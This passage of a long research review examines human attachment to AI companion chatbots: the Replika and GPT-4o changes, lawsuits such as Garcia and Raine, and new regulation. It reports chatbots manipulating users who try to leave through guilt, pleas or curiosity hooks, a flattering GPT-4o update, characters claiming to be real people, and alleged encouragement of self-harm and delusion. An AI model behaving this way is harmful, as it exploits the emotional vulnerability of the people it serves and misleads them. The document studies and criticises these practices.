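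*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, which was under 1% of the total.

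Replika had much the same users before and after the change, but a different mix of them may have been posting. Daily posts quadrupled, and contented users had little reason to write. Some of the anger was also about money, since mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. When the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing a Replika altogether.

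The researchers tested the effect of a colder companion without these complications by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion then rejected them and had lost interest in deep conversation, and others imagined that it hadn't changed. Average expected mourning was 51 out of 100 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth increased attachment, although people may be poor at predicting their own grief.

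Users' beliefs mattered too. When participants also learned that users could return to the original companion, expected mourning fell to 39 for the cold companion but rose to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. In another experiment, participants imagined that their companion had become more capable and was now in love with more than 600 other users. Expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change, even though the description included no change in how the companion treated them.

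### What a loss can reveal

The Replika episode is good evidence that a change in design can distress attached users, but weaker evidence about why they became attached. Users can be upset about losing a feature even if it didn't cause their attachment. If they had never had erotic role-play, they might have become just as fond of their companions for other reasons.

This difference matters for memory. The trials found that giving a new chatbot memory had little effect on closeness. But when a Replika update in December 2020 wiped users' history with their companions, *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that users on Reddit responded with grief. They described a "loss of progress" and expected to have to rebuild intimacy over time.

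How users interpret a change also affects how they respond. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who saw their companion as a person, blamed the company for the change, and kept trying to "rescue" the companion because they believed it was still intact behind the new restrictions. Others, who thought the companion itself had changed for good, grieved and looked back on the relationship. Users may not see the companion as the same one even if the company keeps their account and data. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) notes that some Replika users reached this conclusion in 2023 about the companion in their account.

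### GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but its users reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced the model behind it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Protest posts peaked around the retirement, despite the notice.

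*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days after the replacement. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Among posts complaining about losing the choice of model, 28% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. The complaining posts weren't significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal, which suggests that the grief wasn't only anger at being overruled, but the estimate is imprecise.

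Neither study can show how common such attachment is. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the 61,846 posts Wu collected over eight months came from 6,270. By comparison, ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025.

Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history. This resembles the trials, in which warmth mattered more than memory. But users kept their accounts, so they may have mentioned personalised help and shared history less often because they hadn't lost them.

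Many GPT-4o users refused to accept GPT-5 as a substitute, even though it also conversed fluently. GPT-4o's particular manner probably mattered, since users should have become attached to GPT-5 just as easily if attachment came entirely from projection. However, people don't readily swap one friend for another with similar qualities. A bond can depend on a particular partner even if someone else would have done equally well at the start.

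The model's name also changed along with its behaviour, so some users may have found GPT-5 cold partly because they knew it wasn't GPT-4o. Replika's users, by contrast, had no announcement to influence them.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models really were less empathetic. They sent the same scripted messages about problems such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness to GPT-4o and two later models, and their company's automated tool scored 2,100 replies. The average empathy score was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but gave riskier advice.

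They conclude that what users perceived as lost empathy was a change in how the models handle safety, but the test doesn't establish this. The researchers had instructed every model to be warm, which could hide differences in how warm the models are by default. The scores were also so close to the maximum that they left little room for differences, and a tool that measures validation of feelings may miss the humour or playfulness that a user loved. They also didn't test the full GPT-5.

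OpenAI has treated attachment as something design can influence. According to Wu, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It had also withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too flattering. Users who later missed GPT-4o may therefore have partly missed its agreement with them, as with the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

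Different groups of users also reacted differently to the same replacement. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) classed 78% of 74 Japanese posts as expressing attachment, compared with 38% of 76 English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, but it could also reflect which users posted, what people on each forum consider normal to say, or how GPT-4o sounds in Japanese. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study, Japan was among the countries where people found GPT-4o less human, so a general readiness to see chatbots as human is unlikely to explain the difference.

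A model's launch is better evidence of how bonds form than its removal. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found posts about therapy and emotional attachment on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum as early as March 2023, but they became much more common after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. We would expect this if GPT-4o's design encouraged attachment. But the people posting could differ from year to year, and those who stayed had more time to form habits, so this is weaker evidence than a sudden change among existing users would be.

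### When users say goodbye

Some companion apps respond emotionally when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations per app. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged the app's reply.

Replies to farewells were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells", but no real users took part. Because the same artificial user visited every app, differences between the apps' customers can't explain the results.

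Even so, the companies may not have written these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and Character.AI lets users create characters. A possessive boyfriend character may be popular because users enjoy the drama. The researchers don't know whether the behaviour came from developers' instructions or from how the companies trained the models. But Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid this behaviour.

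The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. The chatbot's reply was random, and participants could leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The averages were:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
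|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but engagement after a neutral goodbye was almost zero, and the largest average increase in time was 82 seconds. The experiment didn't measure whether people came back the next day.

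The extra messages also weren't a sign of fondness. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. When the chatbot hinted that it had something else to say, they stayed out of curiosity. This hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect seems to depend little on a bond with the chatbot. The most emotional replies, such as the plea and the grabbed arm, made people much more inclined to stop using the app.

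Guilt played no detectable part in the experiment, but participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has become attached to a companion after talking to it every night for a year may find it much harder to ignore "Please don't leave, I need you!"

### Who chooses which chatbot

In most comparisons between real products, each product has different users. People choose their chatbots, and those who want a companion are more likely to choose a human-like one. This *self-selection* makes attachment differ between products even where design has no effect.

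The invented scores from the earlier four-group example show how large the problem can be. Suppose that 80% of people who choose the human-like chatbot are highly disposed to see a person in a machine, compared with 20% of those who choose the machine-like one. Average attachment would be 39 for the human-like chatbot and 12 for the machine-like one, a gap of 27 points. If the users of the human-like chatbot switched to the machine-like one, their average would fall to 18. Design therefore accounts for 21 points of the gap for these users, and the other 6 come from differences in who chose each product.

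A survey would therefore overstate the effect of design on these users, while a trial with equal numbers of both kinds of people would put it at 15 points, which is too low.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional signs in OpenAI's data, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. In nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But in the accompanying trial, which assigned voice or text at random, the chatbot's own messages showed such signs more often in text. People probably choose to speak when they want to chat and type when they need help with a spreadsheet, so the difference on the platform is weak evidence of the effect of a voice.

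Customisation raises the same difficulty. Replika's subscribers can make their companion a friend, a partner or a spouse. De Freitas and colleagues found that users in a romantic relationship with their Replika felt closer to it than users who were just friends with it. The romantic setting may have made them feel closer, or users who already felt closer may have chosen it. By contrast, heavy ChatGPT users who had written custom instructions showed emotional signs about as often as those who hadn't. Many people presumably use these instructions for practical purposes, such as getting shorter answers.

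The main part of OpenAI's analysis covered over 3 million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most signs of attachment appeared rarely or never for most people. They appeared regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few users. A small group showed more of these signs over time, but Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or something in these users' lives caused the increase.

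### A year with Character.AI

Following the same people for longer helps only partly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier companionship use. Heavy use may lead people to use chatbots for companionship, but people who strongly want company might also start with heavy use and move on to companionship.

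Those who remained more engaged had slightly lower wellbeing. In the researchers' estimates, less than a third of this link came through reduced in-person contact, although they conclude that reduced contact was the main reason. For each standard deviation of engagement, the link through in-person contact was about −0.02 standard deviations, while the remaining link was −0.05 or −0.06 and wasn't statistically significant. The follow-up survey also measured engagement, contact and wellbeing at the same time, so some people may have turned to a chatbot because they had lost touch with friends.

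### Why the reports are more severe than the trials

The strongest attachments in field studies are much stronger than the mild sadness that most trials measure. In De Freitas and colleagues' survey of 101 Replika users, participants felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a close relative. Another 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, brand or car, though less than a pet. They expected to be about as *disappointed* to lose the app or the car, so they didn't expect to mourn Replika more just because they valued it as a product. However, the researchers recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, which probably attract its most devoted users.

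Conversations provide more direct evidence than forum posts. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding histories that consisted only of role-play. They looked for behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, and separately for signs of harm. The behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories but only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

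The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one such message was enough for a history to count, and some histories contained thousands of messages. The figure for harm might be too low, because people don't tell a chatbot everything that goes wrong in their lives. It might also be too high for typical users, since people who agree to donate their conversations may be unusually involved with chatbots. A transcript that describes both heavy reliance and distress also doesn't show which came first.

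Part of the difference in severity comes from who gets counted. Protest posts and donated conversations overrepresent involved users, while trials recruit many people who would never have chosen a companion chatbot. A four-week trial is also short compared with a relationship of several years, and participants know from the start when it will end. Even a trial with several thousand people couldn't measure a design's effect on outcomes as rare as the deaths that have led to lawsuits.

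Companies could learn more by introducing changes gradually. OpenAI could have randomly chosen which willing GPT-4o users moved to GPT-5 first, then compared their distress with that of similar users who still had the old model. It could also have told some users about the change in advance and others only that a change might come, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its name. Phang and colleagues argue that users should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional wellbeing. Requiring consent would exclude some of the most attached users but still include many people whom a four-week trial could not recruit.

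## Court cases and what experimental evidence can prove

People who sue over a chatbot don't usually have to show what share of the harm came from its design. In most American product liability cases, they have to show that the product was defective and that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defect. If the harm required both a defective design and a lonely user, the design meets this test, even though the harm also wouldn't have happened without the user's loneliness. Some courts ask instead whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

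The user's predisposition still matters, but it works through several separate rules, and some of them count against the company. The details vary between states. This is the usual position:

| Rule | What the court decides | Effect of the user's predisposition |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, often compared with a safer one | Strengthens the claim if many users share it, and weakens it if it is very rare |
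| Foreseeable use | Whether the company could have expected people to use the product this way | Strengthens the duty if the company could expect it |
| Failure to warn | Whether the company should have warned of a risk, and whether a warning would have helped | Strengthens the duty if the company knew or should have known of it |
| Vulnerable victim | How much of the harm a liable company must pay for | Leaves liability unchanged |
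| Comparative fault | Whether the user's own carelessness contributed | Leaves liability unchanged, though careless conduct reduces it |
| General causation | Whether the product can cause this kind of harm | Leaves liability unchanged |
| Specific causation | Whether it caused this person's harm | Can defeat the claim if the harm would have happened anyway |

### Safer alternative designs

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with an alternative the company could have used. A Texas statute requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative design existed, while Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require this. California allows either test.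 Under its risk-utility test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

A randomised trial can provide useful evidence about a safer alternative design, which plays a similar role in court to a control condition in an experiment. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warm and cold chatbots almost equally helpful. The ratings differed by 0.22 points out of 100, with a margin of error of about 2. This supports the argument that a company could make its chatbot colder without making it less useful. The company could reply that users want more than usefulness. Over the month, people found warm chatbots 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, and conversations with them improved mood slightly more. For a companion app, that pleasure is most of what the customer is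 paying for. The trial measured both these benefits and the extra separation distress, but a jury would still have to decide how much each matters.

Predisposition affects this comparison because a human-like design adds more attachment on average when more of its users are strongly predisposed to it, as the invented four-group example showed. The same design could therefore be reasonable in an office assistant and defective in an app for lonely teenagers.

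### Foreseeable use and warnings

Companies must design for the uses they can foresee, including some careless ones. People's tendency to see a person in a machine has been well known since ELIZA, so a company can hardly call it unforeseeable. A misuse defence works better when the user did something nobody could have anticipated.

A plaintiff who sues over a missing warning must also show that the warning would have changed what happened. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on political persuasion suggests that this would be hard if the missing warning was only "this is an AI". Nearly all participants already knew that, and the label had almost no effect. Telling participants about the chatbot's hidden instructions did weaken its influence. A plaintiff might therefore do better by arguing that the company should have disclosed how often users become distressed, or that it had built the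 character to keep them talking. When the user is a child, the warning may matter more to the parents than to the child.

### Vulnerable users

Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a defendant is liable for the full injury it causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A careless driver who fractures an unusually thin skull pays for the whole fracture, even if most people would only have had a bruise. Many American courts apply the rule to mental conditions too, though they can be more cautious when there is no physical injury. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a case where the rule could matter, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. If he proves that a defect did this, OpenAI can't reduce what it owes by pointing out that most users would have been unharmed.

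The rule doesn't make a reasonable design defective or make the company pay for harm that the user would have suffered anyway. In the four-group example, users with a high disposition scored 20 with the machine-like chatbot and 45 with the human-like one. If those points were injuries and the human-like design was defective, the company would be liable for 25 of them, including all 20 that design and disposition produced only in combination. The Shapley value, which splits the joint part equally, would assign the company 15. The law assigns it more because the other cause is the user's disposition, not a second wrongdoer who could pay a share.

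*Comparative fault* reduces the damages a company pays when the user's own conduct was partly to blame. Being lonely or bonding easily isn't careless conduct, but lying about one's age or deliberately getting round a safeguard might be. Juries hold children to a lower standard than adults. A plaintiff whom the jury finds 60% at fault can still recover 40% of the damages in California, but would usually recover nothing in Florida under a 2023 law. These percentages are judgments of blame, so no experiment can determine them.

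### General and specific causation

*General causation* means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm. Randomised trials are very good evidence of this if they measure the harm that the lawsuit is about. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased separation distress but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and their trial was too small to measure effects on something as rare as suicide. Their results therefore don't show whether a chatbot's warmth can contribute to a death.

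*Specific causation* means that the product caused this particular person's harm, which a plaintiff must show to be more likely than not. When the main evidence is statistical, some courts look for a doubling of risk, as the Ninth Circuit did in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. These courts reason that if exposure doubles the risk, half of the cases among exposed people are in excess of the number expected without it. If exposure more than doubles the risk, any one case is supposedly more likely than not to be due to the exposure. Other courts accept a smaller increase if there is further evidence about the plaintiff, such as a lack of other likely causes.

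### One extra case in 23

The evidence on warmth is far from meeting this standard. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots produced one extra case of the dependency pattern (rising separation distress and falling liking) for every 23 people compared with cold chatbots, with an odds ratio of 1.28.

We can estimate the rates from these two numbers. Let *r*₀ be the rate with a cold chatbot and *r*₁ the rate with a warm one. Then *r*₁ − *r*₀ = 1/23, or 0.043, and the odds *r*₁/(1 − *r*₁) are 1.28 times the odds *r*₀/(1 − *r*₀). The rates are therefore about 21% for cold chatbots and 25% for warm ones. (Rates of 75% and 79% would also fit, but only 23% of all participants showed the pattern.) The difference between the rates, 0.043 out of 0.25, is about a sixth of the cases among users of warm chatbots.

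| Comparison | Odds ratio | Implied rates | Ratio of the rates | Share of exposed cases in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm rather than cold chatbot | 1.28 | 25% and 21% | 1.2 | About a sixth |
| Warm chatbot and emotional topics rather than cold chatbot and political topics | 1.70 | 27% and 18% | 1.5 | About a third |

Neither comparison comes close to a doubling, and even the high ends of the plausible ranges fall short of one. Those ranges, calculated from the reported *p*-values, are zero to 30% for the first share and about an eighth to nearly a half for the second.

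An odds ratio above 1 also overstates the increase in risk if it is read as a multiple of the risk. If the starting rate is 18%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rate of about 31%. That is 1.7 times as high, so a lawyer would be wrong to present it as a doubling of risk.

The second row also poses a problem for someone who claims that the design was defective, because it changes both the chatbot and the topic. For a user who talks about their feelings, the relevant comparison is with a colder chatbot discussing the same feelings. If warmth adds 4.3 percentage points whatever the topic, the rates would be about 27% with the warm chatbot and 23% with the colder one, and the excess would again be about a sixth.

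### Why excess cases are not the probability of causation

A trial shows only the net difference between two groups, which doesn't establish the chance that warmth caused a particular case. Suppose that 100 people use the warm chatbot and 25 show the pattern, while 21 of the same 100 would have shown it with the cold one. If warmth prevented no cases, it caused 4 of the 25, or about one in six. But it could also have caused 14 cases and prevented 10, for instance among people who would have found the cold chatbot increasingly unpleasant. The difference would still be 4, but warmth would have caused 14 of the 25 cases, or 56%, so it would more likely than not be the cause of any particular case.

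Nobody used both versions for the same month, so the trial can't show which of these possibilities is true. If the two rates are exactly right, warmth caused at least about a sixth of the cases, and possibly all of them. When a design less than doubles a risk, the statistics alone therefore can't establish that it was responsible, but they also don't prove that it probably wasn't.

Timing causes another difficulty. Someone might become dependent on a cold chatbot after six months but on a warm one after three weeks. At the end of a year, this person counts as a case either way and adds nothing to the excess, even though the warmth caused about five months of extra dependence.

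The figures are also averages, while a court case concerns one plaintiff. Someone who wants company may respond to warmth much more strongly than the average participant, or may have become just as attached to a plainer program years before. Chat histories and earlier medical records could therefore shift the probability a great deal, but they can't establish for certain what the same person would have done with another chatbot.

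### A cold chatbot or none

All of these figures compare a warm chatbot with a cold one. If the comparison were with no chatbot, all 25 cases would be excess rather than one-sixth of them, because nobody can grow more distressed at the end of each week's conversations with a chatbot they don't use.

The right comparison depends on the legal claim. If the claim is that the chatbot was too warm, the court should compare it with a less warm version. If a parent claims that a proper warning would have made her keep her child off the app, the court should compare using the app with not using it. For harms that people also suffer without chatbots, such as depression, this second comparison would require a trial that includes a group that doesn't use a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano ran a trial of this kind and found no significant effect on loneliness.

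The cold versions may also be the wrong alternative for a design claim. A court might find that a realistic alternative was a chatbot of ordinary warmth, and the excess would then probably be smaller.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using the app for about ten months and had written in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of its characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and allowed all the others to continue. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling shows which arguments can succeed in principle, but not that the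 app caused Sewell's death.

The company argued that its app was a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. The judge treated it as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design choices she cited included programming characters to have human mannerisms and failing to confirm users' ages. The complaint described characters that stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and appeared to be typing. The distinction between defects and expressions will be hard to apply to emotional language, the cue with the strongest experimental evidence. A typing indicator is clearly part of the design, but "I love you" is both a product of the design and an expression. The judge also said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, which left that question open.

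The ruling on duty bears most directly on projection. The defendants said they had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to protect him. The judge found it sufficient that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia alleged that Google employees had worried about an earlier chatbot because people are prepared to read meaning and intention into any text in a language they speak. Garcia used this tendency as a reason for the company to take more care.

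Garcia also alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't shown that she usually heeded warnings, but the judge knew of no authority that required her to show this. Another surviving claim was that the characters deceived users by insisting they were real people. At trial, it would have mattered whether Sewell believed them, since many users describe a chatbot as conscious while acknowledging that it is a program.

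A trial would also have had to address specific causation. According to the complaint, Sewell's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, without knowing about Character.AI. The defence could have used this to suggest another cause, while the plaintiff could have used it to show that the therapist lacked the most important fact.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide these questions in this case. News Radio 1450 WILM's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes a mediated settlement with the family. The 2025 ruling remains influential but doesn't bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as extending to chatbots the reasoning that courts had already applied to social media design.

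### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed his misuse of the product, to the extent that his death could be attributed to any cause. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

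These points need separate answers. Breaking the terms of use matters if the company couldn't have foreseen it, but use by teenagers was foreseeable. The plaintiffs' lawyers in related cases cite a Pew Research finding that twice as many American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023. Bypassing a safeguard could count as comparative fault, though a jury would have to consider his age and state of mind. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to specific causation, since OpenAI could argue that he would have died anyway. If the jury rejected that argument, his history wouldn't excuse the company, and evidence that it knew from the conversations that he was vulnerable could strengthen the case against it. The advice to seek help is relevant to whether the product was defective.

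The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court joined it with 11 others and paused them all until a judge could take over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Matthew Raine had opposed the move. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the new judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families' cases were still before the court on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

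In the memorandum asking the court to join the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers blame psychological dependency on ChatGPT's memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, insistence on continuing the conversation and constant availability. In the trials, warmth increased attachment, but the warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so the lawyers could cite the results for either feature but couldn't separate their effects. Memory had little effect on closeness over a few weeks. Nobody has randomly restricted the hours when a chatbot is available and measured the effect on attachment. The plaintiffs may still prove their cases with internal documents and chat histories, which could show what OpenAI knew and how a particular conversation developed.

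State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated complaints that share long identical passages.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

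Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI and its two founders in state court on 8 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and manipulation. Some chatbots imitated characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey*, and others called themselves therapists or doctors. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that the state made further allegations in October, including that chatbots had sometimes advised users to harm or starve themselves.

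Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. To win such penalties, a state generally has to prove that a company broke consumer protection law, but not that the product caused a particular child's illness. Evidence about typical users is therefore much more useful to the state than to a bereaved parent. Children's readiness to trust a familiar character also strengthens the state's case, because it helps explain why the marketing might mislead them.

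The company sought bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that it will keep operating while it looks for a buyer, and that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. The court approved rules for the sale on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). American bankruptcy law generally lets states continue suits that enforce public protections, but they can't simply collect any money they are awarded while the bankruptcy is under way. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on Kentucky's allegations.

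The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that 40 attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale. The company restricted minors' access to some features voluntarily, and the attorneys general are concerned that a buyer could reverse this.

### The social media verdicts

Two verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 show the same difference between a state's case and an injured person's. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law. In Los Angeles, another jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her about $6 million and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

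The companies in the Los Angeles case blamed the plaintiff's difficulties on her home life. The jury had to decide whether the platforms' negligence was a substantial factor in her suffering, not what share of it came from her family. The 70% and 30% figures divided responsibility between two companies and did not measure how much of her problems came from design rather than from herself.

In August lawyers were preparing for the second and third of these Los Angeles test trials, which will raise the same issue with other plaintiffs. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that a lawyer for Meta called the two cases "fundamentally different". In September the parties argued about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such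 evidence could suggest another cause of the harm, or show that the plaintiff was the kind of vulnerable user a company should have expected. Also in August, Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general.

The comparison between social media and chatbots has limits. Lawyers can criticise endless scrolling without objecting to anything that users read, but a chatbot's warmth is mostly in its words. But it is harder for a chatbot company to blame someone else for those words, because its own model generates them, whereas users write most of the posts on social media.

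### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products generally remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that its chatbot isn't a product, as Character.AI did in Florida. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so sadness at losing a chatbot would not be enough by itself.

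A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group it is intended for. A companion app for lonely people would probably have to be safe for them, so their predisposition to attachment would raise the standard.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the defect and the injured person's own fault together caused the damage. A tendency to become attached isn't a fault, but ignoring a clear warning might be, depending on national law. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't by itself reduce the company's liability, which could matter when another user wrote the chatbot's character.

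The directive may also make causation easier to prove. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect probably caused the damage, the court must presume causation, although the company can rebut this. The court must also presume causation when the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A trial showing that a design causes a recognised psychological injury could help with either presumption, even if the design fell well short of doubling the risk. The existing trials would be only a first step, because they measured closeness, distress and reliance rather than diagnosed injuries.

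## Laws and design standards aimed at human-like cues

Lawsuits deal with a chatbot's design after someone has been harmed. Legislatures have started to regulate human-like cues in advance, mostly to protect children. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) counts seven American states with laws on companion chatbots by May 2026, and the European Union and China have written rules of their own. Some of the strictest American rules start only in January:

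| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |
| New York, notices | 5 November 2025 | Tell all users that they aren't talking to a human |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Tell users who might be misled, and remind minors to take breaks |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
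| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 January 2027 | No claiming to be human, and no manipulative techniques with minors |
| New York, unsafe features | 1 January 2027 | No simulated feelings, relationships or opinions with minors |
| China, human-like interactive AI | Draft of December 2025 | No designing for dependence, and intervention when users show signs of it |

The account of China's rules below follows that draft, and the final text may differ.

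### Notices and reminders

New York has the simplest rule on notices. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and another at least every three hours while the conversation continues. According to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores thought such reminders would interrupt the process by which people grow attached to a program they know is artificial.

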